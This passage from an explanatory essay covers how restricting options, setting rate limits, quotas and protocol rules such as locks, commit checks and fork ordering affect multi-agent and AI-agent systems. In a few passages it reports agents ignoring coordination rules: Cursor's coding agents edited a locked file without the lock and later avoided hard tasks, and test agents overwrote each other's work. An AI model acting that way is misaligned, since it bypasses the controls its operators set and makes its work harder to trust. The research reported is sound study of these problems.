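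So far the score has included only the sellers' gains. Buyers gain consumer surplus, which is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they actually pay. With this price formula, it equals half the square of total output. The table adds buyers' gains and a restriction in the opposite direction.

| | No restriction | At most 27 each | At least 54 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 48 | 66 | 12 |
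| Profit of each seller | 1,296 | 1,458 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 | 5,832 |
| Total surplus | 5,184 | 4,374 | 5,832 |

Under the cap, the sellers gain 324 between them and the buyers lose 1,134, so the total falls by 810. A combined output of 54 is also what a monopolist would choose, so the restriction that prevents the sellers' collective loss also acts as a cartel against the buyers. If the score counted buyers and sellers equally, the best restriction would instead force output up until the price equalled the cost of production, and the sellers would make no profit.

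SOAR works with either score, since its proofs hold for any measure of social welfare. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides whose losses the restriction prevents. For example, if a marketplace operator used such a search to maximise the selling agents' combined profit, it could arrive at cartel prices without any seller agreeing to collude.

### Why harmful links are hard to find

Valiant and Roughgarden's result suggests that harmful links may be common in large random networks, but finding them is a separate problem. In *Selfish Routing*, Roughgarden (2002) studied a designer who knows the network, the traffic and the travel-time formula for every road, and wants to close the roads whose closure would most reduce travel time at equilibrium.

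When travel times rise linearly with traffic, leaving every road open results in travel times at most 4/3 of the best that closing roads could achieve. This follows from the bound on selfish routing. Roughgarden proved that no fast algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a better ratio than leaving them all open, unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a map of one-way roads contains two routes, one from start 1 to end 1 and the other from start 2 to end 2, that share no junction. Roughgarden gives every road on this map zero travel time and adds four more roads. A wide road that always takes 1 hour runs from a common origin to start 1, and a narrow road runs from the same origin to start 2. The narrow road takes an hour when all the traffic uses it and proportionally less when fewer drivers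 do. Another narrow road runs from end 1 to a common destination, and another wide road runs there from end 2.

If two separate routes exist, the designer can close every other road. Traffic then splits evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 hours, with half an hour on a narrow road and an hour on a wide one. If no such routes exist, any two routes the designer keeps open meet at a junction. Drivers can switch routes there and use both narrow roads, as they did with the bridge, so everyone takes 2 hours. The trip also takes 2 hours if only one route is open. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best travel time could distinguish 1.5 hours from 2, and so determine whether two separate routes exist.

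The proof also shows that even detecting the problem is hard. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, closures can cut travel time by at most a quarter, and no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish networks where they would do so from networks where no closure would help. When travel times can rise in any way with traffic, leaving everything open can be worse than the best closure by a factor of about half the number of junctions, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor.

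These results concern the hardest cases, which a designer may never meet. In a small system, the designer can try every combination of bans. But the number of combinations doubles with each optional action, so 20 optional actions give about a million possible sets of bans, and the designer must predict how the agents will respond to each one. A designer who suspects a particular action, as on the bridge network, has a much easier task than one who must search every combination.

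### When no ban can help

The search is unnecessary when the structure of the agents' task rules out a Braess-like loss. For networks with one origin, one destination and two-way links, Milchtaich (2006) showed that the paradox cannot occur if the network is series-parallel, meaning that it can be built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. Two separate routes form a series-parallel network, but adding a link between them partway along makes the network no longer series-parallel.

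Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2015), in *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, found a condition that covers more than roads. Each agent in their model needs a set of resources, and its task determines which sets are acceptable. A traveller needs links that form a route, for example, while a computing job may need any one server from a list. The condition applies to any two acceptable sets that contain nothing superfluous. If any resource that the second set lacks is removed from the first, some resource from the second must be able to replace it. Mathematicians call sets with this property the bases of a matroid.

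A job that needs one server meets the condition because any server on its list can replace any other. A company that must cover several regions from different data centres also meets it, where each region has its own list of suitable centres. The travellers on the bridge network do not meet it, because if the wide stretch on the route through A closes, a traveller needs both the bridge and the second narrow stretch to replace it.

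If every agent's task meets the condition, and costs rise smoothly with use or stay constant, then adding a resource or reducing the cost of using one never raises any agent's cost at equilibrium. If even one group's task fails the condition, then for some costs, demands and overlaps with another group's resources, an improvement leaves someone worse off. A particular system that fails the condition may still have no harmful option.

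The condition also rules out cases where removing some agents from a shared system makes the rest do worse, much as adding a road can. In an example from Fujishige and colleagues, one group of drivers avoids a road because other traffic keeps it busy. When that traffic disappears, the group starts using the road, which leads to a stretch where a third group had been travelling without delay. If the third group has ten units of traffic, the total delay rises from 6 to 12 even though fewer drivers are on the roads.

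The theorem gives a quick first check of whether banning an option could help AI agents. If each agent sends its job to one of several servers, banning a server will not make any agent better off at equilibrium. If agents must combine resources, for example by passing a task through several services in sequence, a harmful option is possible and searching for one may be worthwhile. The theorem assumes a very large number of agents, each with a negligible effect, and resources whose performance depends only on their own load. It does not cover other losses, including those from overuse of one good resource and from correlated choices.

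### Learning restrictions from behaviour

An operator who cannot calculate the agents' payoffs may still be able to watch what they do. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) places a restrictor between the agents and their environment. The restrictor observes the system and decides which actions to allow. It needs no information about how the agents work internally, and it gives them no rewards.

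The thesis develops several ways to find restrictions, including eliminating actions, reinforcement learning and exhaustive search. Each applies to a limited class of systems, because Oesterle does not expect the general problem to have an efficient solution. The problem is difficult because agents may change their behaviour while the restrictor is learning about them. A ban that works at first may fail once the agents adapt to it, so the operator has to keep measuring after imposing it. Within those limited classes of systems, restrictions significantly raised social welfare compared with leaving the agents unrestricted.

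The thesis's traffic work, which also appears in *RAISE the Bar*, shows why a good restriction may have to change over time. Oesterle and colleagues joined two Braess networks so that they share some roads. The table gives the equilibrium travel time, which depends on which pair of endpoints most of the traffic travels between.

| Roads closed | Mostly first pair | Mostly second pair |
|---|---|---|
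| None | 17 | 25 |
| The first network's bridge | 15 | 26 |
| That bridge and one other road | 18 | 24 |

Closing only the bridge is the best option for the first pattern of traffic but the worst for the second. An operator who studied the morning rush and then closed the bridge permanently could make the evening rush slower than it would be with every road open.

The team also simulated 56 vehicles on a randomly generated network with 59 junctions. Closing one road cut the average travel time by about 3% over ten runs. Tolls did about as well, though travel times then depended on how much drivers cared about money. The result is weak evidence of how often closures help, because the researchers had searched for a network where closing a single road would help. They also used closures they already knew to be good, partly because of Roughgarden's hardness results, so the experiment didn't test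 whether an operator could find such closures.

### Rules found by evolutionary search

Language-model agents can follow written rules, so researchers can also search over the text of the rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents on a six-by-six grid, where each could see only the squares around it. The agents formed two teams that gathered wood, stone and gems for two building projects. They could also send messages, steal from one another or attack. Every ten turns, the simulation removed whichever agent had contributed least, so harming a rival could help an agent survive.

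The agents' prompts contained a "constitution", a short list of rules in order of priority. In each round of the search, a language model read a constitution and its results, then wrote a revised version. The researchers tested each version in two simulations and kept the better ones. They evolved three populations of constitutions in parallel and exchanged the best members between them every five rounds. Both the agents and the model that revised the constitutions were GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025.

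The score combined progress on the projects, the share of agents that survived and a penalty for conflict. Because four of the six agents always had to be eliminated, the score could not exceed 0.6. The table compares the best constitution with three others over ten runs each.

| Constitution | Score | Project progress | Share of actions spent on messages and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and survive | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
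| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. The first requires agents to deposit any resource their team needs as soon as they have it. Others require them to move towards whatever the team lacks most, to announce a find only if a square holds at least two needed resources, and not to attack or steal unless attacked. Agents instructed to be helpful and honest often used a turn to announce that they had found wood when they could have delivered it. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules made the agents predictable, which reduced their need to talk.

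This is good evidence that a search can produce better rules for a particular setting than a general principle or a single attempt by a model of that generation can. It is weaker evidence that removing options helps, because most of the seven rules are instructions to do something, and only the limits on announcements and aggression resemble prohibitions. Agents under the helpful, harmless and honest rules also never fought, so the whole improvement over those rules came from faster building. Disabling the message action and leaving the other rules unchanged would have been a more direct test.

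The comparison also provides little evidence about self-interested agents. The low-scoring "sabotage" agents behaved badly because their rules required it, and the experiment had no group of agents that pursued their own survival without a constitution. The rules were also only written in a prompt, and nothing enforced them.

The search was not fully reliable. Of three runs with a single population, one got stuck at 0.255 with agents that spent most of their turns talking. The two runs with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. The winning constitution scored 0.577 during the search but averaged 0.556 over ten runs, an expected drop when picking the best of many noisy results. All the tests used the small world in which the rules had evolved, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the rules would work elsewhere. Each search takes about 180 simulations and costs $50 to $100, so an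 operator could afford to repeat the process for each new setting and then test the winning rules on situations that the search had not used.

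## Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit restricts how often agents may take an action without banning it. This suits actions that are useful in small amounts and harmful only in large ones. A single agent that queries a database once a minute causes no trouble, but a thousand agents querying it every second may make it unusable. Banning queries would end the overload, but it would also prevent anyone from using the database.

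### How a rate limit works

Many online services use a method called a token bucket. An imaginary bucket holds up to, say, 20 tokens and gains five a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. An agent that has been idle can therefore use a full bucket to send a burst of 20 requests, but over the long run it is limited to the refill rate of five a second. In any period of t seconds, it can send at most 20 + 5t requests.

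A simple rate limit counts requests per clock minute. With a limit of 100, an agent can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests made in the past 60 seconds. *HiveMind* (2026), which describes a scheduler for agents that share one account with a model provider, uses sliding windows for both the number of requests and the amount of text. When a limit is reached, the next request waits until the oldest one drops out of the count.

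A service can refuse excess requests, delay them or rank them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a mix of these, with one token bucket for all the agents that share an API key, the credential that identifies a customer to a service. It also recommends putting requests from people waiting for an answer ahead of background jobs, and rejecting new tasks once the queue is full. Rejected agents usually try again, and similar agents may all do so at the same moment, so a common precaution is to have each agent wait for a random time first.

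It also matters whether a limit applies to each agent or to a group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents with a fixed pool of API credits that resets daily. If ten agents share 1,000 credits, the pool caps the total, but the busiest agent can empty it before the others start. A limit of 100 credits each prevents this, but if only three agents have work that day, at least 700 credits go unused.

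Limits can apply to the size of actions as well as their number. When a language-model service is overloaded, *BeLLMan* (2025) has the model give shorter answers. In preliminary experiments, the shorter answers cut energy use by about 25% and let the system serve 19% more requests during congestion, with no noticeable effect on quality.

### A quota on the bridge

On the 18-traveller network, everyone pays 360 when bridge use is unlimited and 300 when it is banned. A quota of two crossings a day lowers the average to 297.8. If the two crossings rotate among the travellers, each pays 200 every ninth day and 310 on the other eight. Without rotation, the same two travellers would pay 200 every day.

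The gain over a ban is less than 1%, and an operator can easily lose it by setting the quota too high. Quotas of two, three and four all give the same total cost, a quota of six does no better than a ban, and a quota of eight raises the average to 304.4. Someone also has to run the rotation, and any traveller can save 100 by crossing out of turn. A barrier would be simpler here and nearly as good. A quota is worth the trouble when the first few uses of an option bring large benefits and only later uses cause harm.

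The best quota depends on how many people travel. Suppose k of N travellers cross and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each traveller who crosses pays 10(N + k), and each of the others pays 5(N + k) + 210. Adding these up gives a total of

5N² + 210N + (10N − 210)k + 5k².

In a network with more than ten travellers, this is lowest when k is 21 − N, or zero if N is above 21. Each extra traveller therefore lowers the best quota by one, apart from small rounding differences.

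Under a cap on each person, by contrast, total use rises with the number of people. Suppose each person may cross once every nine days, and the number of travellers doubles to 36. Four people now cross each day, although the best number is zero. The table shows the average cost.

| Travellers | No limit | One crossing each per nine days | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 360 | 297.8 | 300 |
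| 36 | 409 to 420 | 409 | 390 |

With 36 travellers and no limit, between four and six would cross, so the cap does little or nothing. To control total use, an operator has to cap the total or lower each person's allowance as more people arrive.

### Submission limits at conferences and funders

Academic conferences have had this problem since AI made papers much easier to write, because reviewers' time is scarce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the limit is meant to keep the number of papers low enough for meaningful discussion. The two previous editions received about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

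That is about twice the earlier number and above the top of the expected range. The cap may still have reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just grown by 50% and 66%. STOC had also introduced other rules that might discourage submissions, such as a compulsory video of an author explaining the paper. But a cap of five papers per author does little to guarantee a low total. If every paper had a single author, 333 people could have submitted all 1,665 without breaking the rule.

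The effect of a cap also depends on how it counts joint work. STOC limits each author to five submissions, and a paper counts toward the limit of every author it lists. Five colleagues can therefore submit 25 papers if each paper has one author, but only five if every paper lists all of them. STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human, so an author cannot gain extra submissions by listing AI agents.

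The machine-learning conference ICLR limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before, so the limit could directly remove only a small part of the load. The organisers aimed it mainly at mass submission of poor papers. They thought a much lower limit would have been defensible, but chose 20 partly because junior researchers in large groups cannot always control which papers their supervisors join. According to STOC's document, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before.

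ICLR also limits each author to one submission that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and around 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. This rule addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly, but it creates an incentive to list a qualified reviewer who did none of the work as an author. ICLR acknowledges this and says it is watching for such arrangements.

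Capping applications per investigator has had no visible effect on the total number of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH (2025) limited each lead investigator to six applications a year, starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline. It had evidence that AI tools had allowed investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but it said the limit would affect relatively few people.

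A year later the total was still rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round. For the January 2027 round, NIH already had more than 35,000 under review before the small-business deadlines. The notice does not mention the cap or explain the increase, and a lapse in government funding in late 2025 had disrupted the review schedule. The cap may well have stopped the extreme cases, but it did not prevent a shortage of reviewing time. NIH responded by cutting the share of applications that most panels discuss from about 50% to 30–35%, which also affects investigators who submitted only one application.

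A cap on the total avoids this problem. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language technology, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), it will review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Each paper needs a qualified person who agrees to review or chair. One person can support at most two papers, which means up to ten reviews. Papers without such support enter a lottery for any spare capacity.

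When asked whether each newcomer could have one free submission, ACL Rolling Review replied that most people who submitted unsupported papers had submitted only one, and that these papers had still overloaded the reviewers. A limit of one each would have removed few of them. Requiring a reviewer for each paper makes reviewing capacity grow with submissions.

The lottery encourages authors to submit more papers, since an author with ten papers in the draw can expect ten times as many places as an author with one. ACL Rolling Review therefore also caps each author at 20 papers, with at most five as first author. The policy took effect with the October 2026 round, so its results are not yet known. The rules make entry harder for newcomers who know nobody qualified to support them, although the organisers plan a mentoring scheme and have broadened the criteria for reviewers.

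Enforcing caps can also waste good work if organisers choose the wrong papers to reject. Suppose two authors have six papers each under a limit of five, including one they wrote together. Rejecting the joint paper brings both authors within the limit, whereas rejecting each author's latest submission may remove two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem and, using 11 years of ICLR data, finds that a better choice of papers could reduce unnecessary rejections by up to 19%.

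### Crawlers that split their traffic

Website operators face a harder version of the problem, because a web crawler can change its identity much more easily than an author can. AI companies use crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically, to collect training data and to answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that its central servers have to supply.

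Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month, many of them repeatedly, at a cost of more than $5,000. Read the Docs already limited the number of requests from each internet address, but this did little because the crawlers used many addresses. When it blocked AI crawlers altogether, bandwidth for downloaded files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200.

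Some operators spread their requests even more thinly. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, described crawlers that used tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from home connections, and sent no more than one request from each. Any limit loose enough to admit a human reader would also let these requests through, and the site still had to handle the combined load.

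A website can respond by limiting its total traffic, but then human visitors have to compete with the crawlers for what remains. It can require a login, which makes extra identities harder to get but turns away casual readers. Some sites now make each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle. This takes little computation for one page but a lot for millions, so it discourages heavy use without capping it. A per-identity limit is weak when extra identities are easy to get, which is why proposals for limiting AI agents often depend on some standard for identifying them.

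### Congestion control on the internet

The internet handles overload mostly without fixed quotas. In October 1986 it suffered the first of a series of congestion collapses. Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) reports that the data rate between two Berkeley sites about 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers had been resending lost data, which added to the congestion.

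The remedy was a rule in each sender's software. A sender raises its rate by a small, steady amount while data gets through, and halves it when data goes missing. Suppose two senders are sending 10 and 50 units over a link that can carry 60. The link is full, so both halve their rates, to 5 and 25. Each then gradually adds 15, which fills the link again at 20 and 40. After another round they are at 25 and 35. Each halving also halves the gap between them, so both approach 30 without communicating and without any authority assigning shares.

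This works only if senders keep to the rule. A sender that never slows down takes the capacity that the others give up. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) used analysis and simulation to study what would happen if every sender chose its settings to maximise its own data rate. With an older version of the software, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient, because an aggressive sender lost a lot of time recovering when its data was dropped. Newer versions recovered more easily, which made aggression more attractive and the equilibrium very inefficient. An improvement that helped each sender had removed a restraint on them all, somewhat as the bridge did. A simple change to the routers, which dropped more data from the heaviest senders, restored most of the efficiency.

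*HiveMind* applies the same rule to language-model agents. It gradually raises the number of requests running at once while answers arrive quickly, and halves it when they slow down. A proxy, a program that all the agents' requests must pass through, enforces the limit, so it does not depend on each agent's restraint. But the proxy covers only one operator's agents. If many operators share a busy model provider, an operator whose proxy never reduces its requests may gain while leaving the others worse off, so the provider still needs its own limits.

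### Speed limits in financial markets

Trading firms compete mainly on speed and have used automated agents for decades. When news changes what a share is worth, prices already posted on the exchange are briefly out of date. The first firm to react can trade at the old price before whoever posted it withdraws it. Each firm gains from being slightly faster than its rivals, but if they all buy faster equipment, their ranking by speed may not change.

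*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same index of US shares. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed to compete for the same profits. The paper proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then settles them together at one price. A firm then rarely gains anything by being a millionth of a second faster. This limits how often the exchange settles trades, but traders can still send as many orders as they like.

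*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured the races directly, using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade. It found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. The paper estimates that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, but the exchange did not switch to batch auctions, so this estimate was not tested there.

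Restrictions that exchanges and regulators have tried give less encouraging results. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms according to the number of messages they sent, including cancelled orders. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that message traffic fell by 30%, but the gap between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to ordinary investors, widened by 9%. Many of the firms sending the most messages had been offering prices to other traders and had to update those offers constantly to avoid losing money, so the charge discouraged this useful service as well as excess messages.

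A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015, but exempted certain orders that offered prices to others. According to *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017), firms offering prices on Alpha benefited because they could withdraw their offers while incoming orders waited. Trading costs rose across the Canadian market. An exchange that measured only its own results could have counted the speed bump as a success.

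The Canadian message charge is a reason not to treat a high volume of actions by an AI agent as a sign of harm. For example, an agent that checks a shared calendar every minute may be the one that releases unused bookings for everyone else.

### Language-model agents sharing a stock

When a resource renews itself, heavy use today leaves less for tomorrow. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested how language-model agents treat such a resource when they have no quota. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each managed a household's electricity and could draw on a shared reserve. They were told to keep their own supply running, and could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

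All three models preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum renewal rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve. In the 20% case, the reserve had fallen below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents later had to rely more on backup energy. They could have avoided this by reducing their demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about later rounds, so self-interest alone does not explain their behavior. A quota might therefore have served each agent's own goal as well as the group's, but the experiment did not include one.

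GovSim, a widely used simulated fishery, shows how hard it is to choose the right quota. In its standard version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after fishing each month doubles, up to that maximum. Five agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. In one conversation reproduced in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), four agents had caught 10 tons each and a fifth had caught 20. The others questioned the fifth about its catch and proposed a limit of 10 tons each for the next month.

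The limit came a month too late, although it sounds right. If the lake was full at the start, the first catch of 60 tons left 40, which grew to only 80. The table shows how much fish the lake would hold at the start of each month if everyone kept to a fixed limit from then on.

| Month | Limit of 10 tons each | Limit of 7 tons each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (60 tons caught) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
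| 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |

A limit of 10 tons of fish per agent empties the lake even if every agent obeys it, while a limit of 7 tons lets the stock recover. A quota set at the highest sustainable level leaves no margin for error, so an operator needs either a lower quota or one that falls when the stock falls.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes agents that set their own limits. Five agents fished in a version of GovSim. Each needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. The agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulation tested each proposal, and the agents then voted on it. An approved law applied automatically in later rounds, so a cap passed this way was binding, unlike an agreement reached in conversation.

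Caps on catches were the most common type of proposal, at 46.6% of the total, and the agents passed 35.4% of them. When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5%) lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 30 of 40 runs with laws (75%). The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The agents could also pass laws that moved fish between accounts or expelled members, so the result does not isolate the effect of caps.

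When fish were scarce, laws made little difference. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which allowed a sustainable catch of 28 a round, but the five agents needed 35. An equal quota would give each agent 5.6 units, and they would all starve once their savings ran out. Only one run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them.

Rehm then started the group with a treasury of 100 units. When catches are sustainable, the shortfall is at most seven units a round, so the treasury could cover all 12 rounds. But the agents could use it only if they passed a law to share it out, and just 11 of the 40 runs avoided starvation.

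## Protocol rules and shared interfaces

Some losses depend on the order in which agents act, so a cap on the number of actions does not prevent them. Suppose agents A and B share a travel budget of $1,000 and each wants to book a $700 flight. Both check the balance and see $1,000, then both book, and the account is overdrawn by $400. If A had booked before B checked, B would have seen $300 and looked for something cheaper.

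Neither checking nor booking is harmful on its own. Each of the two agents has to check and then book, so the four steps can happen in six orders. In four of them, both agents check before either books, and the account is overdrawn. A protocol rule can forbid those four orders and allow the other two, in which each agent can still check and book.

*CoAgent* (2026) describes a similar accident on a cluster of computers. One agent was repairing every program that ran on a faulty software package, while another was launching a new test program. The first agent listed the programs before the new one existed, and the second read the package before the repair, so the new program ran on the faulty package. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began.

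### Locks and read-before-commit checks

A lock is the simplest rule of this kind. An agent must take the lock before it checks the balance and release it after booking, while the other agents wait. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for agents that share written information, notes that using one lock for all changes works but makes delays grow in proportion to the number of agents.

Agents also handle locks badly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on one project. In an early version, agents claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got only as much work done as two or three. Others changed the file without taking the lock, so it was evidently not a hard block.

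A read-before-commit check avoids most of the waiting. The system records which version of the data an agent has read and refuses to commit the agent's change if the data has changed since. In the budget example, both agents may check the balance, but once A has booked, B's booking fails and B has to check the balance again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that such checks are already common in web services and databases.

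In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for coding agents. It accepts an agent's edit only if no file the agent has read has changed since. An edit to one file can therefore fail because a different file has changed, a conflict that checking only the edited file would miss. An agent whose edit fails receives the new content and a short reservation on the file, so that two agents cannot keep making each other's edits fail.

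In one test, four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in missing code in 16 software projects. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished projects passed.

| Set-up | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% |
| Four agents with separate copies, merged at the end | 63.8% |
| Four agents kept apart only by instructions | 65.4% |
| Four agents with the check | 82.5% |

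The agents often broke the instructions and overwrote one another's work. The advantage of the team with the check over a single agent was less consistent. With two other models, the single agent had a slightly higher average pass rate, although the team passed more tests in total. All the agents worked for one manager, so the experiment did not test the check on agents with competing aims.

Voluntary rules can work within a team. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents announced which file they were working on, but nothing stopped other agents from editing it. The main test had no cases of edits that merged cleanly but did not work together.

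A check can also be too strict. Agents tend to read widely, and most changes to what they have read do not matter to their work. *CoAgent* gives the example of another agent adding a line to a log file. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested an editor and a reviewer working on the same document. Locks and commit checks each discarded the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had done the work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* calls the choice of condition the open question for agent systems. For the travel budget, a better condition would be that at least $700 remains, so that B's booking could still go through if A had spent only $50.

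Cursor replaced the locks with commit checks, which made the system simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin attributes this caution to the lack of hierarchy. The company solved most of its coordination problems by having some agents plan tasks and others carry them out.

### Merge queues and changes that conflict in meaning

A version check can detect that a file has changed, but not that two people want incompatible things. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of coding tasks from two imaginary developers. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants it in descending order. Their agents then both rewrite the same line. Each version works, but keeping either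 one loses the other developer's feature.

When given two contradictory requests, a single agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both in 62% of pairs. Two agents working in parallel, neither aware of the other, did so in 16%. In the other pairs, where the two pieces of code had to fit together, success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. Telling an agent that the other existed made no significant difference, and letting them message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished work, succeeded about half the time. But turn-taking does not scale, because with 100 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

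A merge queue lets agents work in parallel but adds their finished changes to the shared code one at a time. It tests each change together with everything ahead of it and rejects the change if a test fails. If two changes contradict each other, good tests would stop the second, and its agent would have to rework it to fit the first, which causes a delay but avoids a broken product.

The delays could be frequent. *ATM* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 142,000 changes proposed by AI agents, in which about 28% of simulated merges produced a conflict. Adding agents also makes joint work harder. In a small test from *CooperBench* (2026), the success rate fell from 69% with two cooperating agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

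### A fixed order prevents deadlock

Locks can create a new problem, called deadlock, when agents need more than one resource. Suppose two assistants both need the same meeting room and the office's only projector. One reserves the room and waits for the projector, while the other reserves the projector and waits for the room. Neither will give up what it has, so both wait forever.

Two assistants that each need both a room and a projector cannot deadlock if everyone must reserve the room first. Whichever assistant gets the room will find the projector free, because the other is still waiting for the room and has reserved nothing. Both assistants can still use both resources, and the rule only prevents them from reserving the projector first.

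The same idea works for larger groups. In the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

Suppose the forks are now numbered from 1 to 5 and each philosopher must take the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them still start on the same side, but the one between forks 5 and 1 has to start with fork 1. Nobody takes fork 5 first, so anyone who needs it will find it either free or held by someone who already has both forks and will soon finish. This means somebody can always eat, and the philosophers never all end up waiting for one another.

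In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to groups of five identical language-model agents and ran each condition 20 or 30 times. The table shows how often the groups deadlocked with no special rule and no messages.

| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
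| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents moving at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be chance. Identical agents tend to reach for the fork on the same side.

Taking turns solved the problem for three of the models. The Claude agents, however, spent about 36% of their moves waiting, and many of their runs reached the time limit before everyone had eaten, which the experiment also counted as deadlock. A protocol rule can prevent a harmful order of moves without ensuring that agents act when their turn comes.

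Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most. In one prompt, they told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. This rule prevents deadlock, as a single order for all the forks would, because a deadlock requires everyone to hold the fork on the same side. None of the 20 runs deadlocked, and the group ate about five times as many meals per step as before. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random also ended the deadlocks, but the group ate less than half as much as under the left–right rule.

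Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but required four to five times as many model calls. One round had almost no effect, leaving the deadlock rate at 87%. With a single round, agents can announce their plans but cannot adjust them after hearing the others.

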